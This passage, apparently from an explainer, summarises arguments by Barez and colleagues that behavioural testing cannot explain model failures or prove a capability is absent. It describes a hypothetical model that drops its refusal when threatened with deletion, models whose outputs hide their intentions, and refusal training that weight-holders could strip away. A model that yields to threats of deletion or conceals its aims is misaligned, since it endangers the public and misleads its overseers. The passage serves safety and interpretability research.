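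Testing is less adequate for finding out why a model fails. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that normally refuses a dangerous request but complies when the user threatens to delete it. The threat might stop the model from recognising the danger, or the model might still recognise it but give more weight to the threat. Improving how the model detects danger might fix the first problem but would do little for the second. More prompts could provide clues, but to find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to check whether the model still represents the danger, then change that representation and see whether the answer changes.

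Barez and colleagues also think mechanistic analysis is necessary for finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal, for guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs, and for verifying that a model lacks an ability. A single success proves that a model can do something, but however many prompts fail, another might still work. This matters if developers want to publish a model's weights and need to be sure it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A model may refuse in every test because safety training has suppressed the ability without removing it, and someone with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

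Developers can reduce this risk without understanding the mechanism. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers removed dangerous material from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning the dangerous ability after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million words and word fragments of such material. This is good evidence that filtering helps, but it doesn't prove that the ability is absent. A model with internet access might also look up the missing information.

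Mechanistic analysis also cannot currently provide that proof for a large model. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chooses one word, but a dangerous answer could be thousands of words long. Researchers would also have to rule out every other route through the network that could produce the same help.
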